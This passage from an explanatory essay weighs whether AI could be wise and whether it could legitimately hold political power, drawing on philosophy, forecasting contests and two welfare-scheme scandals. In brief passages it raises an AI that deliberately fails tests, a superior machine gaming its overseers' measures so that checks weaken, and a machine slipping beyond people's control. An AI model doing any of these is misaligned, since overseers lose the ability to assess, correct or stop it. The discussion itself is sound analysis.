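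A good judge should also respond to the facts that matter and ignore those that don't. The machine's advice about the wall shouldn't change because the question mentions a sad film, and if it stays the same when the river survey changes, someone should ask why. Testers have to decide which facts are relevant, which is partly a moral question, though many cases are clear. People agree that the day of the week doesn't affect whether a lie is wrong, but they disagree about whether a patient's age should affect her treatment.

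A moral view also gains credibility if informed critics try hard to refute it and fail. Defences of slavery, for example, often relied on claims about enslaved people's abilities that critics showed to be false. This check works less well for a machine that can out-argue champion debaters, because its view might survive through debating skill alone. A council could have an equally capable system argue the other side, but people would still have to judge the debate.

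These checks are better at exposing bad judgement than at confirming good judgement. They could show that a machine contradicts itself less than the councillors do, notices more and is harder to distract, which would be a good reason to consult it. But several ratios of lives to years could pass every check, and the machine would have no further evidence for choosing between them.

### Should people defer to a machine?

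Deference means adopting a judgement because of who or what gives it, without weighing the reasons oneself. People routinely defer to doctors and engineers, but many philosophers think deference is less suitable for moral questions. Alison Hills describes a woman who stops eating meat because a friend tells her it is wrong, and never thinks about why. Even if the friend is right, the woman doesn't understand what is wrong with eating meat, so she can't explain her choice or apply the reason to new cases.

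David Enoch defends deferring to others on moral questions because mistakes can harm other people. He describes a man who tends to support his country's wars at first and later concludes that a more sceptical friend was right. Enoch argues that when the next war approaches, it would be self-indulgent for the man to insist on his own judgement if trusting his friend would make him less likely to support an unjust war. The argument applies equally well to a machine with a good record. But the man relies on his own later judgement to establish that his friend was right. If he had taken his later views from the friend, the record would be no evidence that the friend judges well.

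People can take a machine's judgement into account without simply obeying it. Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that even a reliable system's output should be weighed alongside the user's own reasons, not replace them. His paper is about expert fields such as medicine, but the distinction also matters for ethics. Suppose that some yes-or-no moral questions have correct answers, that a councillor gets them right 70% of the time and a machine 80% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. If she simply adopts the machine's answers, she should always be 80% confident. If she also counts her own judgement, she should be 90% confident when they agree, but only 63% confident in the machine's answer when they disagree. She would still follow the machine, but 63% might be too low for a decision the town could never reverse.

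Lange would have people defer to a proven system by default but reconsider if the question is outside the field in which the system has proved itself, if there are signs of bias or repeated error, if an equally reliable source disagrees, or if the user knows something the system probably missed. A councillor who remembers the town's promise to the people by the river might have the last of these reasons. On questions of value, though, the default would rarely apply, because no system has a proven record of weighing lives against years, and nobody can yet measure the 80% in the example.

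Galatolo and colleagues favour machines that set out the moral considerations and leave the decision to the user. They describe a worry that people who hand over their moral decisions will lose the ability to make them. Lange hopes people will retain their skills if they keep weighing a machine's advice against their own reasons.

Weighing the machine's advice helps only if people have their own reasons to weigh it against. The councillor could be 90% confident when the machine's judgement matched hers because the two judgements were independent. If she had learned her moral views from the machine, the match would give her no extra reason to think she was right.

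## What is wisdom, and could a machine have it?

A large part of what people mean by wisdom is the ability to see what a particular situation calls for. A councillor who lacks it can reason well about ethics in general and still make bad decisions. A machine that had it would be a much better adviser than one that could only list moral considerations.

### Aristotle on skill and wisdom

In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (fourth century BC), Aristotle listed craft and practical wisdom separately among five states through which the mind reaches truth. Craft is skill at making something, so people can judge a shipbuilder by her ships. Practical wisdom concerns acting well, which leaves no separate product to inspect. Aristotle thought deliberate mistakes showed the difference. A doctor who gives the wrong dose on purpose may be as skilled as ever, but someone who acts badly on purpose is not wise.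 Capability resembles craft in this respect, since a system that deliberately fails a test is no less capable.

Aristotle also wrote that "virtue makes the goal right, practical wisdom the things leading to it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* explains that practical wisdom includes working out what a goal amounts to in a given case, as well as finding the means to it. If the council wants to treat the people by the river fairly, it has to decide whether fairness requires a wall, money to help them move, or only an honest warning. Each answer is a different view of what fairness is. Aristotle distinguished wisdom from cleverness, which is skill at reaching whatever end a person has. Cleverness is close to what Bostrom meant by intelligence when he argued that it could serve almost any goal.

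Aristotle thought that some acts, such as murder and theft, were always wrong, but that no set of rules, however complicated, could settle every practical problem. He compared ethics with medicine and navigation, where the right action depends on the patient or the weather. He also noticed that young people can excel at mathematics but are rarely wise, because they haven't had time to become familiar with particular cases.

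Aristotle remarked that young people can excel at mathematics but lack practical wisdom, because wisdom requires knowledge of particular cases, which comes from experience. AI might seem to fit this remark, since it can solve some hard mathematical problems without having lived through anything. However, a language model's training data contains more particular cases than anyone could meet in a lifetime, including court judgments, memoirs and the minutes of council meetings. Aristotle's remark doesn't settle whether reading about so many cases can make up for never having lived through one.

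### How psychologists measure wise reasoning

Psychologists have tried to turn wisdom into something they can measure. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, compare seven theories, including the wise reasoning model of the psychologist Igor Grossmann, one of their co-authors. It has four parts, which a member of the town council might show as follows:

| Part of wise reasoning | What the councillor might do |
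|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | Admit that nobody knows how often the river will flood in 30 years |
| Perspective-taking | Ask both the people by the river and the clinic's likely patients what they fear losing |
| Perspective integration | Look for a plan that takes both groups' concerns into account |
| Flexibility | Expect the town to change, and set a date to review the decision |

Researchers measure these habits by describing a social dilemma and asking people to think aloud or write about what might happen next. Trained raters then score the answers against fixed criteria. The scores measure how someone reasons, not whether their decisions turn out well.

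Wise reasoning seems to be only loosely related to intelligence. In a 2010 study, Grossmann and his colleagues asked Americans of different ages to predict how conflicts would unfold. Older people reasoned more wisely on average, although they did worse on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A 2013 study by members of the same team found that intelligence was not linked to well-being, but that people who reasoned more wisely were more satisfied with their lives and had better relationships, even after accounting for their verbal ability.

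These findings support the common belief that a brilliant person can be a fool. They are weaker evidence about machines, because a loose link between intelligence and wisdom in people doesn't show what happens when developers increase capability far beyond the human range. Wise reasoning also varies a great deal within the same person. In the 2026 journal version of their article, Johnson and colleagues reject the idea that wisdom belongs to a rare elite and say that most people have moments of both wisdom and folly.

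### Does a wise agent need something at stake?

Some critics think that no amount of training could make a machine wise. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a program called ELIZA that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was alarmed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he attacked the AI pioneer John McCarthy's question of what judges know that people cannot tell a computer.

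Weizenbaum replied that people understand one another because they have bodies, were once children and have to face loss and death. A judge who sends a man to prison for ten years knows from experience how long ten years is. A computer has no such life to draw on, so he thought its intelligence would always be alien to human concerns. He concluded that some tasks should never be given to computers, even if computers could do them. He also argued, more narrowly, that nobody should give computers tasks that demand wisdom because nobody yet knew how to make them wise. This second argument would no longer apply if someone found out how.

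In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith similarly distinguished "reckoning" from "judgement". Reckoning is manipulating symbols without any commitment to whether the world is as they represent it. Judgement requires that commitment, along with ethical responsibility and a sense that something is at stake. For example, a flood model may keep giving a 10% risk after its river gauge has sunk into the mud, while an engineer who cares about the street would go and check the gauge. Smith did not see how existing approaches to AI would produce judgement, but he did not claim that only humans could have it.

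Having a stake often makes people less wise, which is one difficulty for this view. In 2014 Grossmann and Ethan Kross asked people to imagine that either their own partner or a friend's partner had been unfaithful. Participants reasoned more wisely about the friend's problem, but the difference disappeared when they considered their own problem as an outsider would. Courts likewise expect judges to withdraw from cases in which they have a personal interest.

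Smith could answer that he meant dispassionate concern for the truth and for other people, which someone with nothing to gain can still have. That seems right, but such concern should show in what someone does, such as checking the gauge. Developers can train a system to check its gauges, and a council can test whether it notices faults as often as the town's engineers, who may be tired or careless. If the system did as well as they do across a wide range of unexpected faults, its lack of concern would be a weak reason to reject its forecasts. Weizenbaum's first argument would still apply, because it is about which tasks people ought to hand over, however well a machine performs them.

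### Machines that monitor their own reasoning

Johnson and colleagues think machines could learn much of what makes people wise. In their account, people use wisdom to handle problems that calculation can't solve, perhaps because the values share no common scale or because nobody can list the possible outcomes. They approach these problems with rules of thumb, stories about similar cases and formal methods. These often conflict, as "look before you leap" does with "he who hesitates is lost". Wise people therefore also use metacognition (thinking about their own thinking) to find missing information, choose between conflicting strategies and check whether the result makes sense.

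Johnson and colleagues give the example of Daphne, a world-class heart specialist who recognises that she doesn't understand a patient's symptoms. She asks a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better, considers whether his knowledge applies to this case, and then adopts his view. They argue that language models are weak at this kind of self-monitoring, and often produce made-up answers when the correct response would be "I don't know".

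The journal article suggests several remedies. Developers could first train a model to recognise when a situation calls for humility, then train it to act accordingly. They could reward it only when both its strategy and its answer are right. They could also add a checkpoint that stops the model when its confidence falls below a set level and makes it try again or look for outside evidence. The article mentions existing systems with separate modules for checking a model's output, though it describes the techniques as imperfect.

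Better metacognition would be useful in government. A model that detected an unfamiliar kind of flood could flag to the council that its forecast was less reliable. But the proposal would still require some value judgements. Johnson and colleagues hope to align AI with good strategies instead of the "right" values. Their example is a bias towards inaction when an action might cause harm by some people's standards. Inaction can also cause harm, as with Yudkowsky's rule of leaving people alone, so someone still has to decide when the bias should apply and how much each viewpoint should count.

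### Early tests of machine wisdom

Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos (2026) gave nine families of language models seven everyday dilemmas in *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas*. In one, a colleague asks you to keep quiet about a spreadsheet mistake in a report that managers have already praised. Each dilemma came with five responses, which the models ranked from most to least ethical. The researchers compared each ranking with reference orders for five virtues. A score of 100 meant a perfect match and 0 meant the exact reverse.

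The models averaged 90.4 for practical wisdom, their highest score for any virtue, compared with 78.0 for courage and 76.9 for temperance. A random ranking would average 50, and swapping two neighbouring responses lowers the score by 5 points, so for practical wisdom the models were typically about two swaps away from the reference order. More than 100 people reviewed each reference order and at least 95% approved it, but they saw the researchers' proposal first, which probably made them more likely to agree.

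The result shows that models can recognise the responses most people consider wise. The test supplied the relevant facts and five written options, so it doesn't show that models could handle a dilemma without them. The models were also instructed not to explain their answers, so the test could not measure their reasoning. Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos themselves say that the scores are not evidence that models have virtues.

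A more demanding design would test how a model's advice changes as events unfold. *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)* (Piran, 2026) proposes scenarios in which some new information should make a model reconsider and some should not. A model that had recommended the clinic over the wall should reconsider if a new survey shows that the river is more dangerous, but not if the mayor just repeats a demand for the wall more forcefully. The model would get credit for holding firm only if its earlier advice had been adequate.

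Before any model was tested, a panel of specialists, people affected by the decision and ethical reviewers would agree on which responses were acceptable. Where reasonable panels might disagree, Piran would score the model separately under each set of assumptions. The scores would therefore measure wisdom by stated standards, which people could still dispute.

Nobody yet knows whether such scores would predict good decisions better than ordinary capability tests do, and finding out may be difficult. In one of Piran's simplified simulations, a study with eight model families detected a modest improvement in prediction only about half the time, and one with twelve detected it about three-quarters of the time.

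### Forecasting as a part of judgement

There is much better evidence about forecasting, which until recently seemed to need judgement that comes with experience. On 5 September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a contest in which hundreds of entrants predict world events. One question was whether an American state or an EU country would restrict data centre construction. No AI had won the contest before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

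A separate comparison on the same platform ended in a statistical tie. Ben Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot in the 2026 comparison.

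The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this test compares new models with human forecasts collected in 2024. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but its criticism is fair. It doesn't apply to the Metaculus comparison, in which people and bots answered the same questions in the same season.

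Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, suggests that people often use judgement because a full analysis would take too long. An AI agent can do a week's research in half an hour, so it has less need for shortcuts. Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question and followed Vatican newsletters to answer another about the Pope's travels. Some of what looks like wisdom in human experts may therefore be a way of coping with limited time, and machines can replace it with analysis.

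Governments have begun to use these systems. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, a forecasting company, has worked for the British government. (Prediction markets are another way for governments to obtain forecasts.)

### Why wisdom is hard to score

Forecasting contests work because everyone can agree afterwards on what happened. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* asks for questions that have an objective answer by a fixed date and a source that settles it. Whether a named NASA dataset will rank 2027 as the warmest year on record is a good question, unlike "Will 2027 be especially hot?"

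Organisers can then score the forecasts. One simple method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the true chance of a flood is 70%. Someone who forecasts 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Someone who exaggerates and forecasts 90% can expect 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. Forecasters get the best scores on average by giving honest probabilities, and luck matters less over hundreds of questions.

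Developers can also use past events to improve a bot's forecasts. They give it only the information available before an event, compare its forecast with what happened, then wipe its memory and try again with different instructions, which is impossible with a human forecaster.

A council's decisions are harder to score, even when it only wants to predict their effects. It needs to know how many people would die if it built the wall or if it built the clinic, but it will see only one of these futures. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year ago AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers are now testing AI on a computer strategy game, where they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

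Long-range and unprecedented events are also hard to forecast. In the summer of 2026, leading forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, which include the Riemann hypothesis, that year. A single miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But forecasters have underestimated AI year after year, perhaps because they usually start from how often similar things have happened before.

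Better models may overcome these problems, but the council would still have no score for its choice between lives and years. It might try to create one by asking whether most residents will be glad of the decision in ten years, which a survey could settle. However, both choices could score well because each would help to create the people who approve of it. Families may move in behind a new wall and be glad it is there, and a new clinic's patients will be glad of the clinic. A good result can also follow from a reckless decision, as when a town ignores a flood warning and the rain stops.

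Johnson and colleagues ask how people would know if a machine became wiser than they are, which again raises the problem of having no standard for judging values. They think tests before release are of limited use, and that society should introduce such systems into real decisions slowly.

### Trusting an intuition nobody can check

Wise people sometimes give good advice that they can't fully explain. If a machine did the same, a council would have to take the advice on trust. That would be risky, because a deep insight and a hidden error in the training data could lead to equally confident advice. Calling the machine wise might add to the risk by discouraging people from asking for reasons.

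One reply is that people already rely on intuitions they can't check. Experienced nurses can sometimes tell that a premature baby has an infection before a blood test confirms it. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded that it deserves trust only when the situation contains reliable clues and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Nurses often meet both conditions, and so do AI forecasters on short-range questions, but a machine that weighs saving more lives against saving more years of life gets no such feedback.

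A second reply is that wisdom need not be mysterious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Aristotle thought that a wise person's decisions are "not mere intuitions" but can be justified by a chain of reasoning. A wise machine could therefore show its reasoning, though Johnson and colleagues note that models often give explanations that don't match how they reached an answer.

Even an invented explanation can contain a good reason. If the machine's stated reason for building the wall is that the town promised one after the last flood, the councillors can look up the promise in the minutes and decide how much it should count. They can do this without knowing what led the machine to give that reason, but not if the only reason it gives is that the wall feels right.

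## Would better judgement give a machine the right to decide?

Suppose a machine had advised a country for twenty years, and everyone who looked back agreed that it had judged better than any legislature, on questions of value as well as fact. Nobody may ever be able to establish this, but if it were true, the machine would be an excellent adviser. Whether it should also have the final say is a question about legitimacy, the standing to make decisions that others have reason to accept as binding. *Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2008) separates two powers that governments claim. These are authority, the power to put people under a moral duty by giving them an order, and moral permission to enforce the order, for example by jailing people who don't pay a tax. A machine that only advises has neither power, however wise it is.

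### The case for rule by the wise

Plato compared democracy to a ship whose sailors fight over who should steer, although none of them has learned navigation. They dismiss the one real navigator as a useless stargazer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy*, Plato thought that politicians win office by appealing to what most people already believe, so experts in manipulation end up running the state. He wanted philosophers with wisdom and good character to rule instead.

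Epistocracy is rule by those who know best. The political scientist Robert Dahl objected that no group of people has the knowledge and virtue it demands. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) points out that a superintelligent machine might have the knowledge, so critics of epistocracy need to explain whether they object to rule by the wise or only to rule by people who wrongly think they are wise.

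The American philosopher Jason Brennan gives a modern argument for epistocracy in *Against Democracy* (2016). He argues that it would be wrong to enforce a jury's verdict if the jurors had ignored the evidence and convicted a man because they disliked his religion. Voters, like jurors, impose their decisions on other people, and many know very little about politics. Brennan concludes that citizens have a right not to be ruled incompetently. Under one scheme he discusses, everyone would vote and take a short test of political knowledge. Statisticians would then estimate how the public would have voted if everyone had got full marks, and the estimate would decide the result. A capable machine could make such estimates much more accurate.

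Richard Arneson, another American philosopher, denies that anyone has a basic right to a share of political power. He argues that because political power is power over other people, only protecting their interests or rights can justify it. In *Defending the Purely Instrumental Account of Democratic Legitimacy*, Arneson (2003) holds that when democracy is legitimate, it is because it produces better consequences over time than any feasible alternative. If a machine would reliably produce even better consequences, his argument would support letting it decide.

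The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test that looks at whether an authority serves the people it commands. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

- People do better at acting on the reasons they already have by following the authority than by relying on their own judgement.
- The matter is one where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.
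- The authority bases its orders on those same reasons.

A machine could easily have the right to order residents to leave a street before a flood. They already have reason to avoid drowning, the machine predicts the flood better than they can, and few people would insist on working out the danger for themselves. It would not have the right to tell people whom to marry, even if it were a superb matchmaker, because it matters more that people make that choice themselves. Choosing between a flood wall and a clinic is a harder case, because residents may value deciding together what kind of town they live in.

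Raz also thought that a legitimate order replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons it covers. That goes further than Lange's advice to weigh a reliable system's output alongside one's own reasons. Rondel (2012) objects in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that good results cannot fully explain why democratic decisions bind people.

### Being right and being in charge

Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but he thinks it is a fallacy to conclude that they should rule. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Suppose one religion is true, and its priests therefore know best how people should live. If knowledge alone gave them authority, they could rule everyone, including people who honestly doubt the religion. Estlund thinks that when people have such doubts, knowing better does not give anyone the right to rule them,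 even if the doubters are wrong.

Estlund requires that a justification for political power be acceptable from every "qualified" point of view, which means roughly every reasonable one. This doesn't give everybody a veto, because the objection of someone who rejects a government because he thinks his own race should rule doesn't count.

Accuracy still matters to Estlund. If people wanted only fairness, a coin toss would do as well as an election, since no one would have more influence over the result than anyone else. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer should not free a prisoner just because he privately thinks the jury made a mistake. The verdict binds him mainly because trials tend to reach the right one. Estlund argues that democratic laws, even mistaken ones, can bind people in a similar way, because democracy does better than chance and better than any other method that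 all reasonable people could accept. He admits that more accurate methods may exist.

Brennan replies that he isn't claiming that knowledge gives anyone a right to rule, only that incompetence takes the right away, as it does from a bad jury. But someone would then have to decide who counts as competent, and reasonable people would disagree about the test. Those who passed might also share a bias that the test didn't detect. Developers may likewise have given a machine a bias that they share and therefore don't notice.

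In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff rejects epistocracy without relying on Estlund's requirement. He argues that an expert's authority has to make up for some weakness in the people who obey, so it fails if their choice to obey is subject to much the same weakness. For example, someone who is bad at judging economic policy may be just as bad at judging which machine understands it.

These replies become somewhat weaker as evidence accumulates. If the machine's flood forecasts had beaten everyone else's for twenty years, it would be hard to call doubts about its forecasting reasonable. But no similar record could settle how it should weigh saving more lives against saving more years of life. Estlund's requirement therefore protects better against a machine that chooses a country's values than against one that predicts its floods.

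### When worse decisions cost lives

Estlund's own theory allows for authority that nobody has agreed to. He describes a flight attendant who orders a passenger, Joe, to help the injured after a crash, and Joe refuses. Estlund thinks Joe must still obey, because refusing was wrong and he can't escape a duty by behaving badly. Joe must obey even if the attendant sends him for bandages when he correctly thinks that water should come first. Estlund uses the same idea, which he calls normative consent, to explain why people who never agreed to be governed should obey democratic laws.

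*Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* uses this idea against Estlund. It argues that if people must consent to whatever solves a grave problem, they should consent to the most reliable method, which may not be democratic. Estlund could reply that reasonable people may reject that method, but this reply is harder to accept as the number of deaths rises.

A legislature could benefit from a machine's better judgement by acting on its advice, without giving up the final say. Suppose the legislature's own decisions on health and safety cause 1,000 deaths a year that the machine's decisions would have prevented. If the legislature followed nine in ten of the machine's recommendations, and each mattered equally, 100 of those deaths would still occur each year. That is a serious loss, but over ten years it amounts to 1,000 deaths rather than 10,000. The case for giving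 the machine power of its own is strongest where there is no time for anyone to consider its advice, as when a dam is about to fail.

A full count would also include the danger that the machine changes or that the wrong people take control of it. Suppose it would save 1,000 lives a year, but each year there was a 1% chance that someone would seize control of it and cause 200,000 deaths. The expected loss would be 2,000 lives a year, twice the gain. If the chance were 0.1%, the expected loss would be only 200, leaving a net gain of 800. Arneson's view could therefore support either side, depending on a risk that is very hard to estimate.

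Amartya Sen observed that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a fairly free press, because politicians who face elections have a reason to respond to hunger. A benevolent machine would need no such incentive, but if it stopped being benevolent, people would no longer have elections to protect them. *Power, not Wisdom* similarly defends democracy as a way to keep power in check that doesn't depend on voters being wise.

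### Equality and control of the machine

Other philosophers think that rule by a machine would wrong people even if its decisions were excellent. Thomas Christiano argues that people have an interest in being able to see that their society treats them as equals. But people disagree about what is just, and they tend to misjudge each other's interests in their own favour. Christiano concludes that giving everyone an equal say is the only way to settle these disagreements while publicly treating everyone as an equal.

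A machine might understand everybody's interests without bias, which would remove part of the problem. Residents would still need to be able to see that it treated them equally, and Rost doubts they could if they couldn't understand its reasoning. But voting doesn't always make equality visible either. A neighbourhood that had lost every vote for a decade might feel more equal under a machine that published what each area received. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists permanent minorities like this one among the difficulties for Christiano's view.

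Niko Kolodny's argument is about social rank. Governments use force, and whoever controls force can usually control other kinds of power too, so someone with more say over its use has a higher status than everyone else. In practice, this argument applies even if a machine rules the whole town, because somebody would be able to retrain the machine or switch it off, and that person would outrank everyone else. The argument seems not to apply to a machine that nobody controls, since no resident would outrank another under its rule.

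The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a person with a kind master is not free, because the master could interfere at any time even if he never does. People living under a machine that nobody could control would similarly depend on its continuing to treat them well.

There is a limit to how many deaths equality can justify, and few people would let thousands drown so that nobody had to take orders from a machine. But most people accept somewhat worse decisions for the sake of equal standing. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed giving educated people extra votes, and few voters today would want that even if it slightly improved the laws. It also takes a value judgement to say how much worse decisions may get before equality should give way.

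### Predicting an election

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, ask why an AI that knows people's values perfectly should not choose what scientists study. They compare this choice to an election. Even if an AI could predict the winner with certainty, announcing it would not replace the election, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. They also think communities form their values partly through deliberation, a view close to Revel and Pénigaud's doubts about a ready-made collective will.

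A forecast cannot replace an election, even if knowing the result makes holding one seem a waste of money. Voting is something people do, and a forecast is only a fact about what they will do. A man may be certain that his partner will agree to marry him, but they are not married until both have said their vows. In the same way, the council could learn from a perfect forecast how residents would vote on the wall, but the residents would not have made their choice until they voted.

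Predicted consent can matter when nobody can ask for actual consent. Doctors who treat an unconscious patient may act on what they think she would want, and then ask her when she wakes up. Heidari and Mohseni similarly concede that, in their own field, extreme urgency can justify putting speed ahead of human understanding. A town might likewise let a machine order an evacuation based on what it predicts residents would want. The town would have much less excuse to decide about the clinic this way, because that decision can wait for a vote.

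### Power that voters can take back

Citizens could also vote to give a machine power over a particular matter for a fixed period, and keep the right to end the arrangement. Legislatures already let central banks set interest rates on similar terms. Estlund requires an arrangement that reasonable people could accept, and those who would never accept that a machine's wisdom entitles it to rule might accept a fair vote to employ it. An equal vote would also largely satisfy Christiano and Kolodny. Heidari and Mohseni allow people to delegate many routine choices, provided they set the standards and can really reject what the AI proposes.

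A permanent transfer is different because, on Christiano's view, a majority may not vote away other people's democratic rights. This seems to protect children who were too young to vote on the transfer and adults who voted against it.

A legal right to take power back would do little good if voters couldn't tell when to use it. Raz wrote that "the legitimacy of an authority must be knowable to its subjects", though Kirby finds that other parts of his work suggest it need not be. If it must be knowable, a machine whose performance nobody could assess would have no legitimate authority, however well it performed.

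Rost argues that a machine far more capable than its overseers would be hard to assess for two reasons. Its decisions would change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without them, and it would be better than its overseers at finding ways to score well on whatever they measured. A legislature overseeing a central bank can watch inflation, question the bank's head and appoint somebody else, and if the bank is secretive, the other checks still work. Rost argues that with a vastly superior machine all the checks would weaken together, because each depends on people being able to judge the machine's work.

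That argument is less convincing for narrow tasks. A country could give the machine control of flood defences in ten towns chosen at random, leave ten others to their councils, and count the deaths and costs in each. The trial would give voters some evidence that did not come from the machine, though it would not show whether the machine had weighed those deaths and costs correctly.

Voters might find it difficult to end the arrangement even if they wanted to. In 458 BC the Romans made Cincinnatus dictator to deal with a military crisis, and he resigned after sixteen days. Rost attributes the success of such appointments partly to the dictator's dependence on other Romans, who could punish him for staying. A machine might not depend on people in this way. People might also have forgotten how to manage without it, or lost the confidence to try. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future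 of the Collective Will* (2025) asks who would be qualified to resist a judgement that everybody considers superintelligent.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Two scandals show what can happen when people can't effectively challenge a government's decisions, even when the technology is simple. In the Netherlands, the tax authority pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and later checks whether they were entitled to it. In a commentary on AI in government, Ramos and Stojmenova Duh write that a self-learning system led to false accusations of fraud against about 35,000 families. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

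Official investigators put much of the blame on people. The software rated applications by risk and selected some for officials to check. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that one of the software's risk indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and ruled this discriminatory and unlawful.

The debts were so large because of an all-or-nothing rule. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that parents who couldn't account for a small part of their costs had to repay the benefit for the whole year. A family that had received €10,000 could owe all of it because of a missing payment of €300. Officials thought the law required this, and the highest administrative court agreed until October 2019, when it decided that the law allowed smaller repayments. Officials also treated families as suspects because of the childcare agency they used, without evidence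 against the individual families. The committee concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it also criticised parliament and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021.

Calling honest parents fraudsters was an error of fact, while using nationality as a risk indicator and insisting on full repayment were errors of law. Politicians also made a value judgement when they demanded a hard line on fraud, which meant accepting more harm to innocent families to catch more cheats. A better machine could have made fewer false accusations. If instructed to apply the all-or-nothing rule, it might also have collected repayments more efficiently.

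Many parents could not find out what they had done wrong, because officials gave poor reasons and withheld or blacked out documents. Parents who reached a court could not usefully argue that the repayment was out of proportion to their mistake, because the judges believed the law did not let them consider that argument.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple division to calculate supposed welfare debts. Between 2015 and 2019, it pursued 433,000 people for A$1.7 billion, according to Ramos and Stojmenova Duh. The software took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost her job and claimed benefits from January to June. The software would record her as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, and calculate that the government had overpaid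 her.

The law based benefits on what people had actually earned in each fortnight, so the scheme was wrong on the law as well as the facts. A Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in its July 2023 report, which found that government lawyers had warned about the problem before the scheme began. Ministers and officials went ahead anyway, and the government did not concede in court until November 2019 that averaging alone could not prove a debt.

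The government had also chosen to make people disprove their debts instead of proving the debts itself. That saved staff time but put the burden on some of the people least able to bear it. The letters did not properly explain the averaging, so recipients often didn't know what they had to disprove, and many had to look for payslips from years before. From 2017, some people won appeals because tribunal members ruled that averaging was not enough to establish a debt. But the department did not appeal against these rulings or change the scheme, and the tribunal did not publish them, so other people could not use them.

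Spotting the mistake in Robodebt's averaging took little intelligence, and the scheme lasted because the people who spotted it could not make the government stop. Both scandals are also evidence against human government, because ministers, officials and judges had years to correct these systems and did not. A capable machine might have found the unlawful step on the first day, explained each debt in plain language and drafted an appeal for anyone who wanted one. People would still need the right to argue that a lawful and accurate rule was too harsh, and someone with the power to change it would have to listen.

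### Who should choose the machine's values?

Voters who gave power to a machine would also have to decide who should set its values. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) ask whether it can be justified to set those values democratically rather than leave them to experts in ethics. If everyone knew the correct values, developers could use them. Because nobody does, supporters of democratic control hope that a fair procedure can justify the choice instead.

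Steingrüber and Baum think the best argument for this concerns coercion. Imagine a shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat. It is the people who chose its values, not the assistant, who are limiting what the customer can do. To show that democratic control is better, its supporters would have to establish four claims:

- An AI's values can coerce its users.
- Such coercion would otherwise be unjustified.
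- A democratic procedure would justify it.
- Experts could not prevent or justify it in some other way.

The first claim often fails for consumer products, because a customer can use another assistant or walk to the butcher. The fourth is also doubtful, because experts could prevent coercion by making sure people have several AI systems to choose from. But residents can't switch to another system when one sets their taxes, so the argument from coercion is much stronger for public decisions than for shopping.

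Experts might also try to justify their choice with a rule for acting under moral uncertainty. Suppose they think there is a 60% chance that saving lives matters more and a 40% chance that adding years does. On the first view, the wall is better than the clinic by 10 points, and on the second, the clinic is better by 20. Multiplying each lead by the probability of that view gives the wall 6 points and the clinic 8, so the experts would recommend the clinic. But they would have chosen the probabilities and the points, and residents could reasonably dispute both.

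Democratic control has difficulties too. A vote needs rules, and some people may reject them. If everyone has to agree, the agreed values may be too vague to guide the machine. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that relying on experts alone or the public alone may not be enough.

### Do people accept decisions made by AI?

The available surveys suggest that many people are wary of AI decision-making. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2020 experiment in Germany by Starke and Lünich, in which people consistently thought it illegitimate for AI to make government decisions by itself. They were more accepting when AI supported human decision-makers. The review also cites a global survey in which 47% of business and government executives were enthusiastic about AI decision-making, compared with 35% of manufacturing and service workers.

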